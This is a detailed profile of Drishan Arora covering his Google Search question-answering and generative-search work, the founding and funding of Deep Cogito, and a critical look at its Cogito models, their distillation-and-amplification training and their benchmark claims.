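# Drishan Arora: from Google Search engineer to co-founder of Deep Cogito

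## Education and work on Google Search, to 2024

Drishan Arora is a machine learning engineer and the chief executive of Deep Cogito, a San Francisco AI company he co-founded in 2024 with Dhruv Malhotra. Before that, he spent almost eight years at Google, where he worked on the parts of Google Search that answer questions directly rather than listing web pages.

Deep Cogito is a small company that takes AI models other firms have released for anyone to download, trains them further and publishes the results. When Deep Cogito launched publicly in April 2025, VentureBeat reported that the company hopes to eventually build superintelligence, meaning AI that is more capable than humans across essentially all intellectual work. Whether a handful of people can get far this way is an open question in the industry. The company presents its founders' years at Google as one of their credentials, though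 most of the evidence about what Arora did there is his own account.

His work at both companies concerns large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce language. Training adjusts the model's parameters, of which there are billions. In pre-training, the first and most expensive stage, the model predicts each next word, or piece of a word, in general text, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make the correct prediction more likely. The resulting base model can continue almost any text, but it is a poor assistant because it may well follow a question with a second question.

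Post-training is the later training that turns a base model into one that follows instructions, reasons or does a specific job. Engineers can show the model examples of good answers. They can also use reinforcement learning, in which they score the model's outputs and adjust the model towards higher scores. SiliconANGLE's *Deep Cogito raises $43M to develop self-improving AI models* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which the LLM works through sample tasks and a second neural network grades its responses. If confident prose earns high scores, training will produce a model that sounds confident whether or not it is right.

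### Education and teaching

Arora studied at the Indian Institute of Technology, Delhi, from 2010 to 2014, earning a Bachelor of Technology in electrical engineering. He then studied for a master's in computer science at Columbia University from 2014 to 2016. These dates come from Stackforce's *Drishan Arora*, a copy of his career profile on a site for finding professionals by their skills. At Columbia he specialised in machine learning and natural language processing, according to CoE-IoT's *Drishan Arora*, a short biography from his time at Google that presents him as a business mentor.

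The same biography describes him as visiting faculty at Plaksha University in India. His course there, "Artificial Intelligence at Scale", focused on bringing AI and language technology into wider use in India. The biography is undated and Arora leaves the teaching out of his career profile, so the years and the number of times he taught the course are unknown.

### Answering questions in Search

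Arora joined Google in Mountain View, California, in September 2016. The only title he gives for the period up to May 2024 is Senior Software Engineer. He describes the job as applying machine learning to natural language with transformers, the neural network design on which today's LLMs also run. (Google researchers published that design in 2017, so the description cannot quite fit his first months.)

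The earlier projects on his list are in open-domain question answering, where the user may ask about anything and the system has to find both the evidence and the answer. Factoid questions can be answered with a short phrase or the name of a thing, according to *Aurko Roy*, the Google Research publications page of a scientist at the company. Arora's examples are "what is the length of the statue of liberty's nose" and "what tissue connects muscles to bones". Someone asking the second question wants one word, tendon, without having to open an anatomy page. The system must find pages on the subject and pick out the right word or two. It must avoid similar but wrong answers such as ligaments, which connect bones to each other and will probably be mentioned on the same pages.

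List questions call for several items. For "symptoms of kidney problems", another of Arora's examples, some web pages may put the symptoms in a list, while others mention them in separate paragraphs. Unlike a factoid system, a system that answers list questions can show only correct items and still fail, because it may leave out the symptom the searcher has.

Arora describes query semantic parsing as representing a query in a logical form that a machine can understand. The question about the statue might become something like length(nose(Statue of Liberty)), which identifies a thing, a part of it and the property wanted. A computer can then look up the answer in a database of facts such as Google's Knowledge Graph. It can also treat "how long is Lady Liberty's nose" as the same question, although the two share few words.

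He also led work on misinformation detection, which used language processing to identify unfounded, misleading or false content in Search. Direct answers make this more necessary because people who see a single answer at the top of the page mostly won't compare it with other results, and a voice assistant that reads one answer aloud gives them even less to compare. CoE-IoT lists Arora as tech lead of the question answering team for both Google Search and Google Assistant, so his job included voice answers too.

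Arora says he also led language-generation projects, in which a model writes text as well as analysing it, in four areas of Search: featured snippets, the short passages that Google places above the ordinary results with a link to their source; "People also ask", the box of related questions that open to show brief answers; autocomplete, which suggests endings for a query as the searcher types; and web ranking, the order of the results.

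A model that writes text has obvious potential uses in autocomplete and related questions. Its use in ranking is less clear, because ranking produces an order of pages and no text. One known technique is to have a model write the questions that each page would answer and then match searchers' queries against them, but Arora does not say whether Google did anything similar. He reports that he received the Google Tech Impact Award for his work on language generation, but gives no year.

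### The last year: generative search

The Google Research abstract that defines factoid questions contrasts them with long-form question answering, which aims to give a paragraph-long answer to an open-ended question. Researchers had done much less work on that harder problem. Arora spent his final year at Google working on a product meant to give the general public such answers.

The product began as the Search Generative Experience. Google announced it on 10 May 2023 in *Supercharging Search with generative AI*, using the example of a family with a dog and children under three asking whether Bryce Canyon or Arches would suit them better. Normally the searcher would break this into smaller questions, search for each and piece the results together. The new system did some of that work and displayed a "snapshot", a written summary with links for further reading. Suggested follow-up questions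 appeared below the snapshot, and tapping one opened a conversational mode that kept the context of the first question. Google began admitting people from the waiting list on 25 May (Esmaeilzadeh and Venkatachary, 2023, *3 new ways generative AI can help you search*).

Google changed the models behind its Search Generative Experience over the following twelve months. At the start, the feature used several LLMs, including MUM and PaLM 2, according to Search Engine Land's *The new Google Search Generative Experience*. On 6 December 2023, Pichai and Hassabis (2023) publicly introduced Gemini, Google's new flagship model, in *Introducing Gemini*. Search engineers had access to Gemini before that day. Google could already report that Gemini had cut the Search Generative Experience's response time by 40% for English in the United States, according to Search Engine Land's *Google Gemini is here*.

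On 14 May 2024, Google began releasing the feature to US searchers under a new name, AI Overviews. Crouse (2024), in *Google I/O 2024*, called it the next evolution of the Search Generative Experience, and Reid (2024), in *Generative AI in Search*, announced that it ran on a custom Gemini model. By March 2025, more than a billion people were using it, according to Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025).

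May 2024 is also when Arora's time at Google ended, by his own dates. Counted back from there, his final year runs almost exactly from the announcement of the Search Generative Experience to the release of AI Overviews, and he names both products in his profile. He writes that he was "leading the LLM modeling" for them and worked across the Search, DeepMind and Gemini teams. (Google DeepMind is the company's main AI laboratory.)

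He does not specify what "LLM modeling" covered, but Google's descriptions of the product give some idea. Google told Search Engine Land that it had trained the system specifically for search tasks, including finding good web results that corroborate the displayed text. The later version works alongside Google's ranking systems and the Knowledge Graph, and Google designed it to show only information that top web results support. An LLM straight from pre-training produces whatever continuation is likely, with or without a source. It has to be taught to write from retrieved pages and stay within them, so much of this work would count as post-training on the definition above.

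Others have described Arora's role differently. In April 2025, VentureBeat attributed the claim to Arora, writing that he "says he led" the LLM modelling for generative search. Later that year, VentureBeat's *Deep Cogito goes big releasing 4 new open source hybrid reasoning models* called him "a lead LLM engineer at Google" without attribution. This describes a smaller role, since there can be several lead engineers. SiliconANGLE's *Deep Cogito releases open-source language models that outperform Llama* (2025) gave only his job title. In a 2026 release, Deep Cogito stated that he had "led Gemini post-training for AI Search".

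The profile and the release can both be accurate, because post-training is part of modelling, but they do not cover exactly the same work. Gemini became public in December 2023, and even with some months of internal testing before that, it is unlikely to account for all of a year that began with MUM and PaLM 2. If Arora led the modelling from the start, he must have spent part of that year on those older models. A reader who misses the words "for AI Search" in the release could easily think that he ran post-training for Gemini itself, the general model behind many of Google's products. His profile does not support that. He places himself in the Search product, working with the Gemini teams, and AI Overviews uses a customised Gemini.

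Another small piece of evidence fits the 2026 wording. On *Deep Cogito*, a page by South Park Commons, one of the company's investors, Arora writes that he is "currently working on RL alignment techniques for LLMs + information retrieval". RL is reinforcement learning, alignment here means getting a model to behave as its developers intend, and information retrieval is the technical name for search. Together, these are close to post-training for a search engine. But "currently" could refer to his job at Google or to the company he was about to start, because Aditya Agarwal of South Park Commons, in *The future of post-training* (2026), dates Arora's arrival in its fellowship for founders to March 2024, two months before the end date in the profile.

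There is little independent confirmation that Arora led the work. His profile lists no papers or patents, the usual way to check an engineer's part in a project. Google's announcements name executives and product leads, as product announcements normally do, so they don't show who trained the models. The claim therefore rests on Arora's word and his company's. It is still plausible, because it is specific about the product and period, closely fits the public chronology, and could be contradicted by many former colleagues. The single title in his profile and the "tech lead" in the earlier biography suggest that he led a project as its senior engineer and did not manage a department.

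### The credit for AI Mode

In the same 2026 release, Deep Cogito credits its founders with helping to build AI Mode, a separate tab in Google Search for longer, more complicated questions. However, Google introduced AI Mode as an opt-in experiment in March 2025, ten months after Arora's stated departure.

AI Mode goes much further than AI Overviews. It splits a question into subtopics, runs many searches at once and combines the results, a technique Google calls "query fan-out". It first ran on a custom version of Gemini 2.0. Google's search engineers and DeepMind researchers also used reinforcement learning to reward the model for statements that were more likely to be accurate and were supported by its source material, and to encourage it to retrieve additional facts. This is a clear example of what Gemini post-training for search can involve, but Google published it long after Arora had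 left, and it concerns a later model than any he could have shipped.

*A closer look inside AI Mode* (Marini, 2025), Google's own history of the product, starts with AI Overviews. Google's researchers noticed that people valued the overviews but could not tell when one would appear, and that some were trying to trigger them. People were also typing longer questions. The team then worked with heavy users of AI on a new interface, tried it on colleagues and trusted testers, and released it as a public experiment in March 2025. Marini's account suggests that the user research followed the general release of AI Overviews in May 2024. If so, Arora had left Google before AI Mode had a design.

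However, parts of AI Mode existed before Google used that name. The conversational mode of May 2023 already let people ask follow-up questions and carried the context over, and Google promoted both abilities again for AI Mode in 2025. By his account, Arora was leading the LLM modelling for the earlier product, so it would be fair to credit him with groundwork that Google later built on. It is harder to place him on AI Mode itself, because Google would have had to start the project internally before he left. That is possible, since large companies often develop products for a year or more before showing them. The credit might also belong more to Malhotra, who had been a product manager at DeepMind and a tech lead in Search.

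## Founding Deep Cogito with Dhruv Malhotra, 2024 to early 2025

Dhruv Malhotra, Arora's co-founder, had also worked on Google Search. On the South Park Commons page, he lists product manager jobs at DeepMind and Google Search, and tech lead jobs at Google Search and Microsoft Office. He worked on generative search at DeepMind, according to an April 2025 TechCrunch article that also appeared as Financial Management's *Deep Cogito emerges from stealth with hybrid AI 'reasoning' models*. ETCentric's *Deep Cogito Is Out of Stealth with Hybrid Reasoning Models* (2025) calls him a Google researcher, which does not match any job he lists. Malhotra writes that he wants to turn technical research into viable businesses.

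Malhotra's surname differs between sources. He is named as Dhruv Malhotra in press coverage from 2025 and in two forms that the company filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission in April 2026, which Innolope's *Deep Cogito Inc* summarises. The announcements of August 2026 name the co-founder as Dhruv Malrana, as does SiliconANGLE's report from the same day.

### An application for a search company

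South Park Commons invests in people who want to start a company but may not yet know what it will do. Arora and Malhotra joined its Founder Fellowship in March 2024, according to *Why We Backed Deep Cogito* (Agarwal, 2026). Their application described a search company, a natural idea given their background. Once they were in the fellowship, Arora told Agarwal that they did not plan to build it.

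South Park Commons told fellowship applicants that it backs the founder and treats the idea as something that comes later. According to its *SPC Founder Fellowship Spring 2024*, fellows received $400,000 on acceptance in return for 7% of the company, and a guaranteed $600,000 in the company's next round of venture funding. The first investment valued the whole company at about $5.7 million before it had a product. It was a SAFE, a short contract under which an investor pays now and gets shares later, usually when other investors set a price.

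The programme also allowed time for a change of direction. When it introduced its first 16 fellows, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, it expected teams to spend 6 to 18 months picking an idea, testing it and raising a seed round, as South Park Commons' *Kicking Off the Inaugural SPC Founder Fellowship* explains. (A seed round is usually a start-up's first substantial investment from venture capital firms.)

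### The plan: Llama 3 at the level of GPT-4

According to Agarwal, Arora planned to start from models that other companies had pre-trained and released, and to raise Llama 3 to the level of GPT-4 by aligning it far better than Meta had. Llama is Meta's family of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, even if the data and training code are not public. GPT-4 was OpenAI's leading model of the previous year, and OpenAI did not release its parameters.

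Meta (2024) released Llama 3 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters and called them the best open models of their class. It had people compare the larger model with Claude Sonnet, Mistral Medium and GPT-3.5, but not GPT-4, so Arora was aiming well above the comparison Meta had chosen.

He was betting that a base model can do more than its makers' post-training brings out. Meta's researchers had found some evidence of this. When they gave Llama 3 a reasoning question it struggled with, it sometimes wrote out the correct reasoning but could not reliably select it over the wrong attempts. Training it on rankings of better and worse answers improved its reasoning and coding. If a model solves a certain kind of math problem in three attempts out of ten, post-training might raise that to eight without teaching it any new mathematics, and this costs far less than pre-training a bigger model.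 Post-training does little for problems the model never solves, so the plan depended on how much ability the base model already had.

This work could not have begun before 18 April 2024, when Meta released Llama 3. Agarwal says the fellowship started in an earlier month, so Arora either described the plan to him some weeks after joining or was planning around a model he did not yet have.

### The setback of mid-2024

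Agarwal writes that three months later, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, part of Google's family of open-weight models, came out in the same week and made Arora's entire approach obsolete. The releases were in fact 26 days apart. Google released Gemma 2 in versions with 9 billion and 27 billion parameters on 27 June 2024, the date given in HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Gemma 2 is now available to researchers and developers* (2024). Llama 3.1 followed on 23 July.

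Agarwal may be thinking of a smaller Gemma 2 model, with 2 billion parameters, which Google released on 31 July, as TNW's *Google DeepMind launches 2B parameter Gemma 2 model* (2024) reported. It came out eight days after Llama 3.1, close enough that someone writing two years later could remember both releases as part of one bad week. "Three months" fits the dates better because it is almost exactly the gap between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, though Llama 3.1 came nearly four months after the end of March.

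Both releases supported Arora's view that small models could come close to large ones. Google described the 27-billion-parameter model, which could run on a single high-end chip, as competitive with models more than twice its size in *Gemma 2 is now available to researchers and developers*. More strikingly, it reported in *Smaller, Safer, More Transparent* that the 2-billion-parameter model beat every GPT-3.5 model on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. Google trained that model by distillation, in which a model learns to reproduce the results of a stronger one. Both claims are Google's own, but the Arena votes came from the public.

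Meta's *Introducing Llama 3.1* (2024) presented a model with 405 billion parameters as competitive with GPT-4, and the programmer Simon Willison agreed the same day that its test scores were in that class. This undercut Arora's plan, because anyone could now download a Llama at the level he had set as his goal. He could still try to reach that level with a much smaller model, but Meta had also replaced its smaller models. Willison noted in *Introducing Llama 3.1* that the new 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions scored significantly higher than the Llama 3 models of the same size. They could also take in about 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, while Meta had trained Llama 3 on sequences of 8,192.

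Meta got part of this improvement from post-training, the stage in which Arora hoped to beat it. Meta post-trained the models in several rounds, used earlier rounds to produce better training examples for later ones, and used the 405-billion-parameter model to improve the post-training of the two smaller models. A start-up that had spent the spring improving Llama 3 70B now had to show that its version was better than a free one from Meta, which had far more computing power.

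Post-training changes one model's parameters, and those changes can't simply be moved to a new model with different parameters, so Arora had to train again. He would still have had his training examples, test questions and code, which can mostly be reused. Agarwal reports that Arora retrained on the new base models, kept to his schedule and got strong results, but gives no scores. Meta's new licence may have helped, because it let developers use the output of Llama models to improve other models.

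Arora could have anticipated some of this. In April, Meta had announced that models with more than 400 billion parameters were still in training and that it would release several new models over the coming months. Willison had been waiting for the large model, but he had not expected a whole new family that also replaced the small ones. Those smaller replacements mattered most to a company working from Llama 3.

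### When the company began

Sources do not quite agree on the founders' timeline in 2024. Agarwal says they were in the fellowship from March, but Arora's Stackforce profile lists him at Google until May and Deep Cogito as starting in June. TechCrunch also dates the company to June, based on filings with the state of California.

June is the best-supported founding date, since a public filing and Arora's own profile agree on it, but the company may have legally existed earlier. Deep Cogito is a Delaware corporation, and Delaware corporations must register separately in California to do business there. If South Park Commons signed its SAFE in March, the company must already have existed by then, but the paperwork could have come later.

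The overlap with Google is harder to explain. South Park Commons' *SPC Founder Fellowship Fall 2024* required every team member in the following cohort to be available full-time by the start of the programme. If the same rule applied in the spring, Arora could not have begun in March and stayed at Google until May. But the later cohort had more than five weeks between the last acceptances and the first day, so "joined in March" could mean that South Park Commons accepted the pair in March and they started later. Arora may also have been on leave or working out his notice. Agarwal was writing from memory about an investment his firm wanted to promote, and he misplaced the Gemma release, so his month deserves less weight than the dates in the profile, though it is not necessarily wrong.

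### The seed round

Sources also give different dates for the company's first large investment. VentureBeat reported in mid-2025 that Deep Cogito had raised $13 million in a seed round that closed in November 2024. Benchmark, a Silicon Valley venture capital firm, led the round. StartupIntros' *Seed funding round for Deep Cogito raising $13M in July 2025* dates the announcement to 1 July 2025, while Raising.fi, another site that tracks funding, gives 3 August. Preqin, which sells data on private investments, lists the round as $10.5 million in July 2025.

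The round more likely closed in November 2024. Deep Cogito stayed out of public view until April 2025, so it could have raised the money months before anyone reported it. At launch, SiliconANGLE reported only an undisclosed sum from South Park Commons, and TechCrunch named no other backer. Funding databases often record the date a deal became public, which would be the summer of 2025 for this round even if the money had arrived the previous autumn.

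Deep Cogito says it spent just under $3.5 million on all its models up to the summer of 2025. The fellowship provided $400,000, with the other $600,000 due only when the company raised its next round. This too suggests that it needed other money well before July, unless cloud companies gave it a great deal of free computing. However, VentureBeat does not name its source for the November date, which was most likely the company. SiliconANGLE reported in 2026 that a new investment of $43 million had brought total funding to more than $56 million. That leaves $13 million for the seed round, which does not match Preqin's figure.

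StartupIntros also lists Spencer Kimball, Gokul Rajaram and Amjad Masad as individual seed investors. Eric Vishria of Benchmark joined the board as part of the deal, according to VentureBeat, and the filings of April 2026 list him as a director alongside Arora, Malhotra and Schuster Tanger. Innolope shows Arora as both an executive officer and a director but Malhotra only as a director, so it is unclear what role Malhotra had in the daily running of the company by then.

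### Forking Llama

Agarwal thinks the main obstacle for Arora was the industry's belief that a leading model cost billions of dollars, which a company with a few employees did not have. People had good reason to believe this. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model on more than 15 trillion tokens, using over 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost tens of thousands of dollars each. When Agarwal tells people how little Deep Cogito spent, he writes, they either don't believe him or dismiss the result as "just a fine-tune".

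Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further, often on a modest set of examples for one purpose. Thousands of people do it, and it is hard to build a valuable company on something so easy to copy. Agarwal and Arora chose instead to say that Deep Cogito was "forking" Llama, an open-source term for copying a project's code and developing it separately. The MariaDB database began as a fork of MySQL. Agarwal points to databases and operating systems as fields where forks have grown into companies, and an investor who remembers those will see why a start-up need not pay to develop the first version itself.

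He also defends the word as technically accurate, because Deep Cogito continued to pre-train the base model before doing any alignment work. That would change the model more deeply than ordinary fine-tuning, since it goes on learning from large amounts of text. The extent of the change depends on the amount of text, and Agarwal gives no figure. In its launch post, quoted by TechCrunch, the company referred to "post/continued training" as if the two were one stage, and it had used only a fraction of the computing power that others typically use for it. Deep Cogito probably added little text compared with Meta's 15 trillion tokens.

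The comparison is weaker in other respects. Someone who forks a database gets the source code and can rebuild or change any part of it, whereas someone who downloads Llama gets the parameters but not the data used to train them, and so could not make the base model again. Meta's licence also requires a business with more than 700 million monthly users to get separate permission. The argument also does not show that leading models are cheap to build, because Meta had paid for the expensive part, and Deep Cogito would need Meta or a similar company to pay again each time it wanted a better base model.

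It is unclear whether Benchmark heard this pitch. Agarwal dates it to "a few weeks after", but the passage he is referring to covers both the retraining of 2024 and the public releases that followed. If he means the retraining, the two men worked out the pitch in the autumn, shortly before the seed round closed. If he means the releases, it came after Benchmark had invested. The press had not adopted the new word when Deep Cogito came out of stealth on 8 April 2025. VentureBeat's *New open source AI company Deep Cogito releases first models* describes the models as "fine-tuned from Meta's Llama 3.2".

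## The Cogito models of 2025 and the claims made for them

VentureBeat's description could fit only the smallest of the five models Deep Cogito released that day, because Meta's text-only Llama 3.2 models have at most 3 billion parameters. SiliconANGLE reported that the series drew on both Llama and Qwen, an open-weight model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. Deep Cogito released more models in July and November 2025. In April and July, it credited its results to iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), in which developers repeatedly use extra computation to get better answers from a model and then train the model to give those answers directly.

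### How the training loop works

Each round has two steps, according to Deep Cogito's *Cogito v1 Preview* (2025). In amplification, the model uses more computation than usual on a question. It may write out its reasoning, produce several answers, or check an answer before giving it. In distillation, the developers train the model to reach the improved result without the extra computation. They then repeat both steps with the new model, which should reason better.

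Suppose a model gets a certain kind of question right 40% of the time. Five independent attempts will include at least one right answer about 92% of the time (1 − 0.6⁵). If something can pick out the right one, the slow five-attempt system is far more accurate than the model alone, and its answers are worth training on. If training lifts the model to 60% on a single attempt, five attempts will include a right answer about 99% of the time, and the developers can move on to harder questions.

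The difficulty is picking good answers to train on. A computer can test a program by running it, but it has no such test for a condolence letter or legal advice. The developers could use the answer the model gives most often, but where that answer is wrong, training on it will make the mistake more frequent. Deep Cogito writes in a footnote that it uses the method in all domains, including those where answers are hard to verify. It does not explain how it tells good answers from bad ones in those domains, which is what another developer would most need to know.

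### The comparison with AlphaGo

Arora compares the method to the way AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, improved by playing against itself, according to VentureBeat. His company gives more detail in Deep Cogito's *Cogito v2 Preview* (2025). AlphaGo's neural network suggests promising moves, and a search then explores where they lead. The developers retrain the network on how often the search tried each move, so that its first guess comes closer to what the search would have concluded. The next search begins from those better guesses and goes further. (Strictly, this describes AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 successor that learned without records of human games.)

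A language model that writes out its reasoning is also searching, in a looser way. Deep Cogito argues that most developers have improved only this half of the loop, by letting models reason for longer without making the first guess better. The company calls the quality of that first guess the model's "intuition".

The comparison is weaker on the most important point, because the rules of Go decide a winner in every game. Paul Christiano, a researcher who had worked out a similar method for language, drew the same parallel in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, which he first posted in October 2017. When he reposted it in 2019, the reader Charlie Steiner pointed out that someone wins a simulated game even if both players move at random, so the program always gets some information from outside itself. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero was in general "better-grounded" than his own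 method and more likely to be stable.

Most language tasks have no clear measure of success comparable to winning a game of Go. Two summaries of a report can both be good, and a model that grades its own summaries may come to favor what it already tends to write. Deep Cogito partly acknowledges this difficulty, saying that improving a model's first guess is particularly hard when the reasoning is as unstructured as an LLM's. AlphaGo's success is a good reason to try the loop on language, but little evidence that it will keep working.

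### Where the idea came from

VentureBeat reported that Arora describes IDA as a novel alternative to the usual training methods. Applying it to open-weight LLMs and selling the result may have been new in 2025, but the idea was already more than seven years old. The best-known account is *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* by Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), who wanted to train AI on tasks too complicated for a person to judge, such as designing a transit system.

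Their solution is to have the AI being trained help the person. A human expert, H, breaks a question into smaller ones, gives each to a copy of the model, X, and combines the answers. To compare two transit plans, H might ask separately about cost, usefulness and possible problems, then decide how much each should count. The developers train X to predict the answer of the whole team, written Amplify(H, X). As X improves, so does the team, which gives X better answers to imitate. The team only has to do slightly better than X alone for this to work.

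Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five artificial problems. One gave the model a fixed way of shuffling 64 items and asked where an item would be after a number of shuffles. For 20 shuffles, the human would ask where the item is after ten, then where an item in that position goes after ten more. The model learned all five tasks almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to break up a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. But a short program stood in for the human, and the researchers wrote that the experiments did not show whether people can break up real problems this way.

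Deep Cogito kept the loop from the 2018 paper but describes no human expert inside it. The paper includes a human, H, because nobody has written down what a good answer is. That standard exists only in how H chooses questions and weighs the replies, and the model, X, is supposed to learn it along with the skill. If Deep Cogito's model just reasons for longer and checks its own work, the standard has to come from somewhere else.

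The company's use of the name is still defensible. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) defines amplification as a human answering with access to a model, but adds that the procedure does not always need a human. Christiano himself had suggested that a system could call a model many times to "think longer", which is close to what Deep Cogito does. The larger difference is in purpose. Christiano and colleagues were looking for a training signal that would stay true to what people want, while most of Deep Cogito's evidence is about test scores.

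### Cogito v1, April 2025

Deep Cogito released its first models on 8 April 2025, with 3, 8, 14, 32 and 70 billion parameters. Each could answer directly or write out intermediate reasoning steps first. The company said a small team had developed them in about 75 days. Seventy-five days before the release was late January, more than seven months after the company's founding, so the figure probably leaves out earlier work on the method.

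Deep Cogito claimed that each model beat the best open model of its size on most standard tests. The scores reported by VentureBeat support this for general knowledge but not for mathematics. In the table below, MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering dozens of school and professional subjects, and MATH is a set of competition problems. The DeepSeek models are Llama models that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained on the output of R1, its large reasoning model.

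| Cogito v1 model | Test | Cogito | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, direct | MMLU | 65.4% | 58.7% (Llama 3.2 3B) |
| 70B, direct | MMLU | 91.7% | 85.3% (Llama 3.3 70B) |
| 8B, reasoning | MATH | 60.2% | 80.6% (DeepSeek R1 Distill 8B) |
| 70B, reasoning | MATH | 83.3% | 89.0% (DeepSeek R1 Distill 70B) |

The 32-billion-parameter Cogito model scored 91.8% on MATH in reasoning mode, well above the 70-billion-parameter model. The most likely reason is the base model. Llama 3 has no 32-billion-parameter version, so the smaller Cogito must be built on Qwen, whose models were known for being good at mathematics. If that explains the gap, the choice of base model affected this score more than doubling the model's size did, and perhaps more than Deep Cogito's training did.

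Deep Cogito offered its 70-billion-parameter model's lead over Llama 3.3 70B as evidence for IDA, because Meta had distilled its model from a larger Llama. But the two companies' finished models also differ in training data and much else. A fairer test would be to train one base model on the same data with and without IDA, or to show that scores rise with each round.

The company was candid about some other weaknesses. Its 8-billion-parameter model scored over 89% on tests of calling outside software tools, compared with 35% to 54% for Meta's, but the company said in a footnote that most of this gap arose because Meta's model hadn't been properly trained for the task. Deep Cogito also removed test questions from its training data by string matching, which catches exact copies but would miss reworded questions.

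### Cogito v2 and shorter reasoning

Cogito v2 followed on 31 July 2025 with models of 70, 109, 405 and 671 billion parameters. The largest is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token. Deep Cogito trained the three smaller models mainly to answer better without writing out their reasoning. It trained the largest differently, to improve its reasoning as well.

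That recipe relies on process supervision, which means scoring the steps of a model's reasoning as well as its final answer. Many developers train reasoning models with reinforcement learning that scores only the final answer. A model that tries three wrong approaches before finding the right one then earns the same score as a model that starts with the right one, so training may reinforce the unnecessary steps. Deep Cogito wanted to discourage this, but it has not published how it scores the steps.

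VentureBeat gave an example from the company's own testing, which asked whether a train travelling at 80 miles per hour could reach a city 240 miles away in under two and a half hours. The model divided 240 by 80, got three hours and answered no. It used fewer than 100 tokens, while DeepSeek R1 used more than 200. The question requires almost no reasoning beyond the division, so it illustrates the saving well but can't show whether short reasoning is enough for hard problems.

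Deep Cogito reported reasoning chains 60% shorter than DeepSeek's across its wider tests, but it identified the DeepSeek model as R1 in its summary and as R1 0528, the May 2025 update, in its detailed results. The update generally reasons at greater length than the original, so if the 60% figure is for the update, the reduction relative to the original would be smaller.

Deep Cogito said its 671-billion-parameter model matched the latest DeepSeek models and fell slightly short of the best closed models, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus. It added that those two were stronger than its chosen tests might show. VentureBeat reported that the model exceeded DeepSeek's March 2025 version of V3 in direct mode, where Deep Cogito claimed only to match it.

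### What the $3.5 million paid for

When it released v2, Deep Cogito said it had trained all eight Cogito models for less than $3.5 million. It had released nine by then, but two of them had 70 billion parameters, so "eight" evidently counts sizes. The figure covers the creation of synthetic and human training data and more than a thousand training experiments. The company calls this "all costs" but does not mention salaries. Even if all the money had gone to the experiments, they would have averaged less than $3,500 each, so most must have been small.

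VentureBeat compared the $3.5 million with the reported $100 million or more for some of OpenAI's leading models. The comparison is misleading because OpenAI's costs include pre-training, which Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek had already paid for in the models Deep Cogito built on. DeepSeek's base model alone was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to *Cogito*, an entry in the European Open Source AI Index, a Dutch-backed database that checks how open AI models are. The $3.5 million is better read as the cost of post-training a range of existing models, and it is low for that work. Deep Cogito wrote that it had not yet used as much computation as post-training usually needs.

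The figure is also Deep Cogito's total as of July 2025, so it can't include the training for v2.1, which came out almost four months later. Together AI, which hosts the models, still repeated it for the whole Cogito family when describing v2.1.

### The "best open-weight LLM by a US company"

On 19 November 2025, the company released an improved 671-billion-parameter model, which Deep Cogito's *Introducing Cogito v2.1* (2025) called the best open-weight LLM by a US company. Its first footnote disclosed that Deep Cogito "forked" an openly licensed base model from November 2024 by the Chinese company DeepSeek and did the post-training itself.

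The German technology site The Decoder put the objection in its headline, *The "best open-weight LLM from a US company" is a finetuned Deepseek model*. It also questioned the date. DeepSeek did not release its V3 base model until December 2024, so The Decoder guessed that Deep Cogito had used R1-Lite, an earlier reasoning model. That guess is probably wrong. The European index and the download description for the previous version, Deep Cogito's *Cogito v2 preview*, both give the base as DeepSeek-V3-Base, and v2.1 used the same base as v2, according to the footnote. Deep Cogito most likely got the month wrong.

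The company made the model's origin less prominent, though it did not hide it. In July the download had "deepseek" in its name, as Willison listed it, and in November the name was just cogito-671b-v2.1. Taken literally, the claim is about who released the model, and Deep Cogito is a US company. But many readers will have taken it as a claim about what American laboratories can build, which makes it very important that a Chinese laboratory did the pre-training.

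The base model also matters for judging how much Deep Cogito added. The Decoder named OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b among the American models that v2.1 was supposed to have beaten. In August 2025 the testing company Artificial Analysis, in a passage quoted by Willison, had called gpt-oss-120b the most intelligent American open-weight model but ranked it behind DeepSeek's R1 0528. DeepSeek made R1 0528 from the same V3 base, so its own post-training had already produced a better model than the best American one. Deep Cogito could therefore claim the best American open-weight model by doing about as well as DeepSeek had. Gpt-oss-120b is also much smaller and can run on a single high-end chip.

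Another candidate for the leading American open model that week was Olmo 3, which the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle made in the United States from the beginning. The institute did its own pre-training and published the data and code as well as the parameters. Olmo 3 is far smaller, with 32 billion parameters in the version that Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* lists for December 2025, and its maker is a non-profit. It has the better claim to the title if "open" and "American" cover the whole process, but that doesn't make it the more capable of the two models.

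### Independent tests and the models of late 2026

Outside tests confirm some of the scores claimed for v2.1. Opper, a company that sells access to many models, reprints results from Artificial Analysis on its page *Cogito v2.1*. The model scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 85% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Together AI lists nearly the same scores, 77.72% and 84.69%.

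Mathematics is again the exception. Together AI lists 89.47% on AIME 2025, an American competition for strong school students, but the independent score is 73%, a difference of about five of the year's 30 problems. Deep Cogito ran each problem 32 times and averaged the results, so its higher score is unlikely to be due to luck. Different prompts or limits on answer length could account for some of the gap. Short reasoning may also leave the model less room for error on hard problems, and Cogito v1 had trailed in mathematics too.

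The company's main claim for v2.1 was efficiency. In the company's own tests, the model used an average of 4,894 tokens per question, the fewest of the models compared, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro used the most at 9,178. At the price Opper gives, $1.25 per million tokens, an average answer would cost about 0.6 cents. The saving is substantial for a business that sends millions of questions, provided the answers are as good.

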